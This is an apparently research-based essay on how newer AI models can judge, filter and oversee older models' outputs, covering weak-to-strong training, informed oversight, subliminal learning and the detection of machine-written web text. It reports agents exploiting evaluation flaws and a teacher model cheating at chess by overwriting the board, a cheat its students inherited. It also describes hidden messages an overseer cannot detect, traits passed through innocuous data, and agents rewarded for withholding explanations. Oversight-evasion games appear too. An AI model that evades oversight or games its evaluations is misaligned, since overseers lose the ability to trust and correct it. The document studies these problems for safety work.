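This shows that an old model's labels can bring out almost all of a newer model's ability on at least one task, but not that the method works more widely. Anthropic says the agents also exploited flaws in the evaluation in ways it hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

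### Avoiding an error and pointing to it

A developer could use the student as an error detector by flagging every label that differs from the student's own answer. In the table of 1,000 questions, this would flag 150 labels, 120 of them wrong. As a verifier, the student would accept about 96% of the correct labels but reject only 40% of the wrong ones. Although it has recovered half of the performance gap, it would still miss 180 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes.

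Students with the same PGR can have different rejection and acceptance rates. Another student might correct 200 of the supervisor's mistakes but miss 110 questions the supervisor got right. It would also answer 790 questions correctly and have a PGR of 0.5, but its rejection rate would be 67% and its acceptance rate 84%.

Asking the student whether a label is wrong is a different test, because the student must judge the supervisor's answer after seeing it, perhaps with a persuasive argument for it. Qwen2.5-72B could solve the problem about prime numbers but still accepted GPT-4o's faulty solution to it. Explaining what is wrong requires a further ability, which weak-to-strong training does not teach.

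A student can also copy an error while having the information needed to avoid it. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train a simple classifier on the internal states of students that had learned from weak labels. On a selection of language tasks, the classifier was right 78% of the time on average, noticeably more often than the students themselves. The same kind of classifier reached only 72% on models that hadn't learned from the weak labels. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the students' internal states, even though the students' own answers didn't fully reflect this. However, training the classifier required correct answers, which the students didn't have.

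Uzunoğlu and colleagues also needed true answers to pick out wrong labels. They used a separate set of questions with known answers to train a small network, which estimates the probability that an answer is right from the weak supervisor's internal state at the end of that answer. On the multiple-choice questions, the network distinguished right labels from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.92, and 98% of the labels it selected were right.

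More direct ways of judging the labels did much worse. On mathematics problems, choosing the answers for which the weak supervisor's stated confidence was highest produced slightly worse students than choosing at random. On the multiple-choice questions, labels chosen by publicly available reward models, which are built to score answers, were less useful than random ones for six of the eight students. The students learned a good deal from the randomly chosen labels, though no one had identified which were wrong.

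## What a stronger reader cannot see in an output

A writer may have information about its output that a reader can't get from the output itself. An output can also change a model that trains on it in ways that neither the writer nor a reader would predict. Both possibilities conflict with Premise 5, which is that everything that matters in an output leaves a visible trace that a sufficiently capable reader should be able to find.

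### The informed oversight problem

Training an AI agent on scores from a more capable overseer pushes the agent toward whatever scores well. But the overseer may score an output wrongly, despite being smarter, because the agent had thoughts that the overseer didn't. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about this problem under the name "informed oversight", and it was one of eight research topics in an agenda by Taylor et al. (2016).

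Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, put the problem formally. A weak agent A produces an output y, whose real value is U(y), and a strong overseer B gives it the score B(y). The scores reward the right outputs if A can't predict any error in them. In symbols, the expected error has to be zero given everything A knows:

E[U(y) − B(y) | what A knows] = 0

An overseer can be right on average and still fail this condition. Suppose half of an agent's outputs are worth 1 point and half are worth nothing, and the overseer can't tell which are which. Its best option is to give every output 0.5, and those scores are perfectly calibrated. But the agent can tell which outputs are bad, and each of those gets half a point too much. Good outputs score no higher, so if bad ones take less work, training will push the agent toward them.

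Once a developer stops training a predecessor, that model can't adapt to the scores in this way. That removes part of the problem, but the overseer still can't pick out the predecessor's good outputs.

### Outputs that a smarter overseer can't judge

One example in the entry is a partly completed Sudoku. The agent solves the whole puzzle but hands over only some of the digits, which are good if they belong to a full solution. A partly filled grid can break no rule and still have no solution. In a four-by-four Sudoku, which uses the digits 1 to 4, the top row might begin 1, 2, 3, which leaves only 4 for the last square. If the last column already has a 4 further down, no digit fits in that square.

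The agent knows that its digits work because it has the rest of the solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if there are many solutions, the one it finds probably won't match the agent's digits, so it has to search for one that does. A computer can do this almost instantly for a newspaper Sudoku, so the example needs a puzzle too large for the search to be practical.

One-way functions give another example of this, one that doesn't depend on the size of a puzzle. Such a function is quick to compute, but working backwards from its result to the input is infeasible. Cryptographers designed SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones, to behave like this. Suppose the agent picks a secret string x, puts 111 in front of it, applies SHA-256 and outputs the result. The output is good if the agent made it this way.

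If x is 128 bits long, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An overseer that tried a trillion of them per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The agent knows x only because it chose x. A more capable overseer might find a weakness in SHA-256, but that would mean SHA-256 was never a one-way function.

In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that don't contain a hidden message. The agent knows whether it included one. If pictures with and without messages look equally ordinary to anyone who doesn't know how the agent hides the messages, the overseer has to give both the same score. In the extreme case, the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of picture is zero, so no reader can do better than guess.

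Originality in art raises a similar difficulty. If an agent copies a little-known painting, an overseer that has never seen the original can't tell from the agent's painting that it is a copy. Having seen more paintings would help, but a more intelligent overseer hasn't necessarily seen more. If the agent looked at other paintings while it worked, the overseer can check which ones. If the agent memorized the original during training, the evidence is in the agent's parameters, and the overseer needs a way to find it.

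In each case, the output doesn't show how the agent made it, and the same output could have come about in another way. An everyday example is an older model's note that its code passed every test. A newer model can run the tests again, but it can't tell from the note whether the older model ever ran them.

### Knowing everything the agent knows

An overseer would meet Taylor's condition if it could work out everything the agent knows about how good an output is. This is easier than following every calculation inside the agent. In linear regression, for example, a computer fits a straight line to data. Finding the best line by hand is laborious, but once the computer has found it, the line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

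It is much harder to determine what a large neural network knows. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down many correct formulas without proving them. An overseer could have understood every argument Ramanujan was able to give and still have been worse than him at predicting which formulas were true.

The condition may also be stricter than safety requires. An overseer whose only job is to prevent harm might need to know little more than whether the agent is trying to cause it. However, such an overseer couldn't reward good consequences that only the agent foresaw, so training wouldn't encourage the agent to use that foresight.

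A more serious objection is that the condition may not be enough, because the overseer could know everything the agent knows and still give the wrong score. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and a harmless-looking way of thinking might happen to produce outputs that exploit a flaw in the scoring, even if the agent doesn't know about the flaw.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning show that an output can carry something that its writer presumably doesn't know is there. The experiment in which paraphrases passed on a love of dolphins is one example. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of their work as follows:

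1. They gave a model a standing instruction to love a particular animal. This model was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times, discarded replies that contained anything else, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those replies without the instruction.
4. They trained another copy on numbers from the original model, which had no such instruction, as a control.
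5. They asked both copies to name their favorite animal.

The students often picked up the preference. The researchers then tested preferences for actors and politicians, and used chess moves as well as numbers. In one case, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

The effect varied considerably. It was smaller for Gemma than for Qwen and almost absent for Mistral's Ministral. Qwen even became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Chess moves generally transmitted preferences less well than numbers. Single digits transmitted them better than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected a smaller range of numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

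They also looked for the preference in the numbers themselves. Teachers favored numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, but so did the model without the instruction. A simple classifier trained to tell the two sets of numbers apart had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The numbers must differ somehow, since the control student didn't acquire the preference. Small differences add up over many samples, so a better classifier might learn to separate the two sets if it had enough labelled lists. But separating them wouldn't reveal that one set makes a model prefer pandas.

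Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much learning to predict each number would push a model toward or away from naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favorite. They then trained the model on the same lists but skipped selected numbers, such as those that pushed it away from elephants. This changed the model's stated favorite.

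The numbers here had no author to recognize. The most useful ones varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that no reader could list what each number does, because its effect depends on the model that learns from it.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the content of the data matters so little. As Egan and colleagues summarize it, if the teacher and student started from the same parameters, a small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

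An invented model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this works. Its answers about numbers depend on u + v, and its answers about animals depend on v alone. The teacher and student both start with u and v at 0. Training raises the teacher's v to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student is then trained only to match that output. Since u and v affect the sum equally, this training raises both to 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's numbers and has half of the teacher's preference about animals.

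A reader who sees a number output of 1 can't tell whether parameter u or parameter v changed. Another model whose number output depended on u and a third parameter, w, could learn the same numbers without changing v.

The general argument is short. Let d be the teacher's small change in parameters, and let J be the matrix that converts such a change into a change in outputs. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

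d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever kind of output J describes. J is the same for both models only because they share a starting point.

In many experiments, an instruction changes the teacher's behavior but not its parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation. An instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed pattern, a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns to produce that pattern itself.

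*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original experiments, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models, so a shared base may not be necessary. Still, a successor that starts from its predecessor's base model is much more likely to inherit hidden preferences than one with a newly trained base.

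### Bias that depends on how the student trains

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* challenged the importance of the effect. LoRA's rank determines how many added parameters it trains. The study found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when it trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on context. One student that had learned to prefer wolves named them in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in 13% without any instruction. Before training, the figure was 9%.

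Feng and colleagues traced the peak at intermediate ranks to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The earlier study used the same rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained.

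More data closed this gap. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly, so the transfer doesn't require LoRA. The number of different lists mattered more than the amount of training. Training on 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect at the higher ranks than training on 25,800 lists twice.

Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the teacher's preference is a relatively simple way for a student to fit the teacher's numbers. Restricting the training favors simple solutions. Adding data does too, because it makes memorizing every list harder.

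The same 25,800 lists can therefore be almost harmless or strongly biasing, depending on how a developer trains on them. No reader, however capable, can determine which from the lists alone. Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors of machine-written data consider how a developer will use it.

### Beyond favorite animals

Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills and harmful behavior can pass to a student in the same way preferences do.

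In one experiment, a teacher model learned to count letters in lists of words, then answered ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%. In a similar comparison with slightly different training, a control student that learned from the original model's answers didn't improve.

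Another teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student saw only numbers in training, but afterwards it answered in French to 23.5% of requests with women's names and none with men's names. A different teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

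In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, not just from the tokens it wrote, so someone reading the number lists would have had less information than the students. The letter-counting student learned from the text alone, so that experiment is the fairest test of premise 5. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, a student trained on text alone learned the right answer format but none of the skill.

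Subliminal learning also occurs in other models and with other biases. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found it in models that process images. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found that, in seven of eight models, students acquired their teacher's preference for particular answer letters in multiple-choice tests. The shifts ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

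### Subtle traces that a reader can find

A related experiment, known as phantom transfer, gives premise 5 more support. Its teacher models preferred a target, such as the United Kingdom, and answered ordinary requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. Fixed rules and a language model removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The language model was told what the target was and instructed to flag even subtle signs of it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including some whose base model differed from the teacher's.

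According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the filtered answers did contain faint traces of the preference, and that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading them. Those traces may explain the transfer between different base models. If so, a stronger reader has some chance of finding a bias that can spread to any model, while the biases hardest to see mostly affect models closely related to the teacher.

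*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) presents a simple way to find such traces. The method converts a dataset's answers into embeddings, subtracts the embeddings of unbiased answers, and looks for the topic closest to the difference. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.83 when the researchers knew which model the teacher was and 0.46 when they didn't. Different teachers seemed to express the same bias in different words. A developer that has kept its old model would have the easier version of this task, in which the teacher is known.

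### Reading the agent's reasoning

The usual reply to the informed oversight problem is that an overseer can read the agent's reasoning or ask for an explanation instead of relying on the output alone. If the agent reveals the rest of its Sudoku solution or the secret string x, even a weak overseer can check the output quickly.

An unsigned comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight*, another copy of Taylor's entry, points out that this works only when a good output has a short proof. Suppose the agent must output a random string without making it by applying SHA-256 to a short string that begins with 111. Revealing that short string would prove that the output was bad, but the agent has nothing it can reveal to prove that an output is good. The cat pictures have the same problem. The overseer could require the agent to generate the string in a verifiably random way, but jessicat doubts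 that this would help with very different tasks.

An agent may also get a lower reward for explaining itself honestly. Christiano considered rewarding the agent for the overseer's score plus a measure of how informative its explanation was. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders objects that this fails when a good explanation would lower the overseer's score. Suppose the overseer gives a copied painting 9 points if it thinks the painting is original and 2 if it knows it is a copy, and a full explanation adds 3 points. The agent then gets 5 points for explaining fully, compared with 9 for staying silent. Raising the reward for explanations to 8 points would make honesty the better choice, but the agent might then choose paintings because there is a lot to explain about them. The Arbital comment warns of a similar effect.

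Reading the agent's reasoning directly avoids some of these incentives, but it only works if the overseer understands how the agent thinks and the agent reasons where the overseer can read it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

Even complete written reasoning might not reveal a subliminal trait. Cloud and colleagues used written reasoning as training data, along with numbers and code, after filtering out references to the trait. A teacher model also can't explain how its numbers will affect a student if it has no information about that effect.

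A developer can look inside the models instead. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject changes its internal activity in ways that reveal the subject, and that simple tools can detect the changes.

Egan and colleagues recovered hidden preferences from parameter changes by assuming that a preference is more consistent across tasks than a skill. Suppose three copies of a model train on different datasets from one teacher. A hidden preference contributes 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 to their parameter changes, while a skill contributes 2, 6 and 10. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. Dividing each average by the variance of the three values gives 50 for the preference and about 0.56 for the skill, so the preference stands out.

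The researchers then exaggerated the change they had found, and the model began to mention the teacher's favorite animal in answers about other subjects. But the method always produces some result, so a person has to judge whether it represents a trait. It also requires several varied datasets from the same teacher and the base model to train on them.

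## Filtering older models' text out of training data

A developer that collects web pages to train a new model will also collect pages written by older models, including the developer's own. It might want to remove such a page because a machine wrote it, because its quality is poor, or because it would give the new model an unwanted trait. These reasons call for different filters, which depend on different kinds of recognition.

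An authorship filter removes text because a machine wrote it. It requires only detection, unless the developer wants to remove a particular model's text, which also requires attribution. A quality filter removes poor text regardless of who wrote it, so it depends on finding errors. It should remove a careless page written by a person and keep a good page written by an older model.

A trait filter is meant to keep a bias or habit out of the new model. Searching for telltale phrases may remove most examples of a visible trait, such as a habit of claiming to be another company's model. But even a very capable reader may miss a hidden trait, as in subliminal learning. The practical substitute is to remove everything written by the model suspected of having the trait, which again requires identifying which texts that model wrote.

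None of these filters requires self-recognition, but the related problem of self-preference could distort a quality filter. A new model that overrates writing from its own family would keep too many of its predecessors' pages.

A quality filter is also a poor substitute for an authorship filter, and can even let nonsense through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that feed junk to web crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, produces a maze of pages whose text looks like English but makes no sense. A Nepenthes page ended up in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from the web archive Common Crawl. The page contained a sentence about "the Red Sox against the Dutch" and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter scored it 0.985 for being English.

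The researchers reproduced FineWeb's filtering and found that it kept 3% of the archived maze pages. Most of these pages might have been discarded even if they had made sense, because *Recycling the Web* reports that quality filters often discard up to 99% of a web scrape. The filters in the study didn't separate the tools' defective output from clean text of the same kind. A current chat model would presumably recognize the nonsense at once, but running one on every page is expensive.

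### How much of the web machines wrote

Estimates of machine writing on the web vary partly because researchers count different things. The company Graphite analyzed 55,400 English-language articles and lists published since 2020 and found that about half of new articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). The share among all existing pages is lower because many pages in a crawl are years old. Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. In the latest crawl, from July 2026, one page in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited it (Chavda, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026).

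*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure from the largest of these samples, 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls. It estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

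Differences in language can't explain why Pew's figure is so much lower, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. But they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and corrected for detector errors, while Pew reported the share of pages its detector flagged.

The basic idea of such a correction is simple. Suppose a detector catches a share s of machine-written pages and has a false-positive rate of f. If it flags a share q of all pages, the true share of machine-written pages is

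p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For example, if a detector with a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3% flags 21% of pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.21 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version that combines two detectors. They estimated false-positive rates from crawls before 2022, when there was very little machine-written text, and catch rates from texts of known origin. They let both rates vary by language, and the false-positive rates also vary by site type and page length.

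The correction works on totals, so a developer can know fairly precisely that a quarter of its pages contain machine text and still not know which pages to filter out.

For training, the share of tokens matters more than the share of pages. *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?* (Russell, Glickenhaus and colleagues, 2026) studied AI text that developers collect from the web, rather than text they generate for training. According to Desai and colleagues, the paper labelled 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 as AI-generated. Five of its seven authors also wrote the technical report on the Pangram 4 detector, so the labels probably depend on that detector or a related one.

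The 31.1% isn't directly comparable with the 24%, because longer pages count for more when the share is measured in tokens. But it shows that a lot of machine-written text gets through ordinary quality filters.

Excluding obscure websites wouldn't remove all the AI text from training data either. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected tier and 11.6% in the most connected one, which includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union. Dropping the two least connected tiers would discard about 70% of all pages, and at least one in nine of the remaining pages would still contain AI text.

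### Whether machine text harms a new model

The best-known argument for an authorship filter is the risk of model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when models train on the unfiltered output of earlier models, rare kinds of text disappear from their own output, which becomes narrower.

Suppose one human document in 1,000 is about beekeeping, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 random documents. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that model never writes about beekeeping and the next model learns only from its output, the subject is permanently lost. Each later generation can lose more subjects in the same way.

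*Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage of collapse, in which models lose rare material, and a late stage, in which their output no longer reflects the variety of the original data. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) predicted that models could also lose skills and stop improving as they grew, and tested its theory on arithmetic and on text from Llama 2. A later proof, which *Context Collapse* summarizes, showed that under some conditions as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data.

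Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can prevent collapse by keeping the human data and adding machine-written data to it. To see why, suppose a model estimates the average length of human sentences from a sample, with an expected squared error of e. The model then writes a sample of the same size, a second model estimates the average from that sample, and so on.

If each model sees only the newest sample, every generation adds another e, so the expected squared error after ten generations is 10e. Now suppose each model sees all the samples so far, including the human one. The tenth sample is then only a tenth of the data, so its random error shifts the estimate a tenth as much and adds only e/100. The total after ten generations is

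e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 1.55e

The error never exceeds 1.65e, however many generations follow. The real web is closer to this second case, since most old human-written pages stay online. But the example assumes that each generation adds the same amount of text, and the error could grow further if machines wrote much more each year than people ever had.

In another 2024 paper, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that selecting synthetic data with a verifier can be enough to prevent collapse. This favors filtering by quality over filtering by authorship, at least where a verifier can tell good text from bad. A verifier can reject a wrong proof, but it can't supply text that the models never produced, such as documents about beekeeping. Much of the web also consists of opinions, stories and advice, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

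More recent work has mostly found that the effect of training on machine text depends on its kind and amount. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* to compare ordinary web text, rephrased web text, textbooks that a model had written from scratch, and mixtures. Models trained on the synthetic textbooks were clearly worse at predicting other kinds of text, especially when there was little data, which resembled model collapse. But the right kind of synthetic text, mixed with natural text in the right proportion, substantially improved the models, even though it contained a narrower range of word sequences.

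*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures the value of derived text, such as paraphrases, as "token effectiveness". If paraphrased tokens have an effectiveness of 0.4, then 100 billion of them are worth as much as 40 billion fresh tokens. The measured effectiveness depended on model size, the number of training tokens per parameter and the amount of derived text, and adding more derived text eventually stopped helping. The largest model in these experiments had only 600 million parameters, so the exact values may not apply to current models.

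*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) also used natural documents that a model had rewritten. The best proportion of rewrites increased with scale and differed between mathematics, code, question answering and general web text. A developer that removed every machine-written token would lose the benefit of these rewrites.

These findings are less reassuring about text from predecessors than about synthetic text in general. The rewriting model had more training compute than any of the models trained on its rewrites, so it may have added knowledge they lacked. A weaker predecessor has less to add. Developers also choose the documents and instructions for rewrites, whereas machine text on the web includes whatever people published. Still, for a developer with plenty of human text, the risk of collapse in a single round of training is probably small.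 Such a developer has better reason to remove bad pages than all machine-written ones.

### Filtering a billion documents

Suppose a developer wants to remove all machine-written text from one billion documents. If 31% of them are machine-written, there are 310 million machine-written documents and 690 million human ones. A detector that catches 97% of the machine-written documents misses 9.3 million. If its false-positive rate is 0.01%, it also discards 69,000 human documents.

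At the rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, filtering would reduce machine text from 31% of the collection to 1.3%, still well above the 0.1% in the proof about model collapse. To reach 0.1%, the detector would have to catch about 99.8% of the machine documents.

The filter could discard more human documents than Carbon's test results suggest. Carbon made one mistake on 9,687 human texts, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.05% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing at least that well. At 0.05%, the filter would discard about 340,000 human documents. The rate could also be higher on new pages. Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human. If all of those flags were mistakes, a filter with the same error rate would discard 3.45 million human documents.

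Cheaper readers make more mistakes. The table applies Desai and colleagues' reported prices and false-positive rates to the billion documents. Their documents averaged 751 words, so a billion of them would contain roughly a trillion tokens.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Human documents lost | Price per 1,000 documents | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | No errors in 9,687 texts | – | $376 | $376 million |
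| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 69,000 | $93 | $93 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | About 0.1% | About 690,000 | $27 | $27 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 14.8 million | About $2 | About $2 million |

These are mostly list prices, and a large customer would pay less. OpenAI's discounted batch service lowers the price of filtering with GPT-6.1 Sol to about $12.5 million. A developer that runs its own model would pay only for the computing. Even so, the filter would use a lot of computing that could otherwise go into training.

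The human documents that a filter removes by mistake will tend to be those that resemble a model's writing, and they may be concentrated on certain kinds of sites. Visokay and colleagues found that an open version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than another detector, Binoculars, on government and university sites, but more on commercial ones. A filter that removes most of one unusual kind of human writing causes, on a smaller scale, the loss of variety it was supposed to prevent.

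Machine text is harder to detect in languages other than English. On a multilingual benchmark, Binoculars caught only 15% of the non-English machine text. Detection rates for English are therefore a poor guide to how much machine text a filter would leave in the rest of a collection.

The simplest way for a developer to filter out chatbot text is to use only pages from before late 2022, which avoids nearly all of it without a detector. But the new model would then learn nothing about later events, and old pages can be edited after the cutoff. Desai and colleagues excluded some supposedly human web texts from before 2022 because someone had added AI-written summaries to them.

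### Training a small classifier on a strong model's labels

A developer can cut the cost by having a strong model label a sample of the documents and training a small classifier on those labels. Labelling one million documents with Gemini 4 Carbon would cost about $93,000. The small classifier would then label all one billion.

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. A classifier with 3 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 trillion operations for a 1,000-token document, and 6 × 10²¹ for a billion such documents. A graphics processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 4,200 hours, which would cost around $12,500 at $3 an hour. Including the labels, the total is roughly a thousandth of what it would cost to have Carbon read everything.

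Visokay and colleagues scored all 5.1 million pages with a classifier of this size, the open version of Pangram, which its developers built from Llama-3.2-3B. A trained detector can do as well as a general-purpose model on ordinary text, since the commercial Pangram 4.1 matches the best chat models.

However, a small classifier may lose some of the strong model's abilities, especially on unfamiliar text. It is trained only on the labelled sample, so it may learn patterns peculiar to the models in that sample. That may be why the Longformer detector did much worse on new kinds of text than on familiar ones. AI prose based on a person's ideas is another weak point, and the trained detector ProseLens missed far more of it than Claude Fable 5.2 did.

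The classifier can also copy labeling mistakes that follow a simple pattern, such as marking every press release as machine-written, just as a student model can when trained on a weak supervisor's labels.

Measuring the classifier's false-positive rate requires many documents known to be written by people. If the classifier flags none of n such documents, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 human documents with no false positives, and these should resemble the pages that the classifier will filter. A small classifier usually outputs only a score, while a strong model also outputs an explanation with quoted evidence, so a person can review doubtful cases.

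The developer can recover some of what is lost by sending uncertain cases to the strong model. If these were 1% of the billion documents, reading them with Carbon would cost about $930,000. Pages that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence would never reach Carbon.

A classifier trained on labels for machine writing can't judge whether a page is accurate, so a quality filter would need new labels. The strong model may be unable to label text usefully for a hidden trait, in which case training a smaller model on its guesses wouldn't help.

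### Edited text, new models and distilled models

Whether to keep human text that a model has lightly edited depends on the aim of filtering. A strict authorship filter would discard a page written by a person even if a model had changed only a few words. A quality filter would assess the page as it stands, and keeping it would often be the right decision.

Heavier rewriting is harder to handle. The page may still contain a person's knowledge and experience, which a developer worried about losing rare subjects would want to keep, but it also has a model's style, which a developer might not want the next model to learn. Visokay and colleagues count both fully generated and edited pages in their 24%, so that figure overstates how much text an authorship filter could remove without losing human ideas.

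If only part of a page is machine-written, as with old web pages that have AI-written summaries, the developer could remove that part and keep the rest. The detector would then have to classify each passage separately, with less evidence for each one.

Text by very new models is hard to detect because a detector can only learn from models that existed when its training data was collected. It may still recognize text from newer models, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol recognized each other's stories as machine-written, but it will probably miss some of the newest text.

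A second detector may not catch what the first one missed. Visokay and colleagues considered using the commercial Pangram 4 alongside the open version, but its errors were too strongly correlated with the open version's to count as independent evidence. Two detectors trained on similar examples may both miss text from the same new model.

A lack of labelled examples is mainly a problem with other companies' latest models. A developer that has kept its own predecessor can generate as many as it needs before it starts filtering. It can also keep the unfiltered pages and filter them again once it has examples from newer models, though this won't help any model it has already trained on those pages.

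Distillation hardly affects a filter that removes all machine-written text, but it can cause errors when a developer wants to remove only one model's text. Desai and colleagues found that the best readers attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. This is consistent with Elon Musk's testimony that xAI, which makes Grok, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and with a US advisory that says Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5. If OpenAI used these readers to remove GPT's writing from its training data, it would also remove much of the text written by these other companies' models.

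Whether removing the imitations would be a mistake again depends on the aim. If OpenAI wanted to keep GPT's style out of a new model, it might want them removed too. If it wanted to keep out a hidden preference, removing them would probably discard useful text for little benefit, because such preferences pass most easily between models with the same base.

Identifying the exact model version that wrote a text would be even harder. Suppose a developer discovered an unwanted trait in one of its recent models and wanted to remove only that model's text. Even the best readers could usually identify only the lab whose model wrote a page. The developer could compare how probable the page was under each of its stored models, but running several large models on a billion documents would be expensive.

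When a developer generates training text itself, it can record which model wrote each document. If it later finds a problem with one of those models, it can remove every document that model wrote without having to recognize them.

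## Stronger models as overseers of weaker ones

Older models often stay in use after their successors come out because they are cheap or a product depends on them. A developer may want its newest model to check their work as they produce it, and perhaps use the results to train them. Researchers call this kind of checking oversight.

### Which model is ahead

The usual term in the literature is scalable oversight, and its meaning has shifted. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. A new model that oversees its predecessor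 fits the 2016 definition because it saves human attention, but most later work studies the reverse problem.

A stronger model commonly oversees a weaker one by grading an older model's answers, auditing the logs of an older model that is still deployed, or scoring a smaller model's answers during training.

In a chain of oversight, each model instead supervises its more capable successor. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes such a plan. Copies of one model work with human researchers to assess whether the next model is safe. If it passes, it joins the workforce that assesses the model after it. The hope is that each model can manage the next one as long as the capability gap between them stays small.

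The two directions are connected because a developer needs some reason to trust its newest model before relying on it to oversee older ones, and in this plan the chain provides that reason.

### Oversight as a game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the capability gap affects oversight by having 14 models play games against one another. In each game, a Guard oversees a Houdini, which tries to get past it.

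| Game | Guard's aim | Houdini's aim | Who gains from greater general capability | Estimated Guard success, 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret enemy | Avoid being voted out | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
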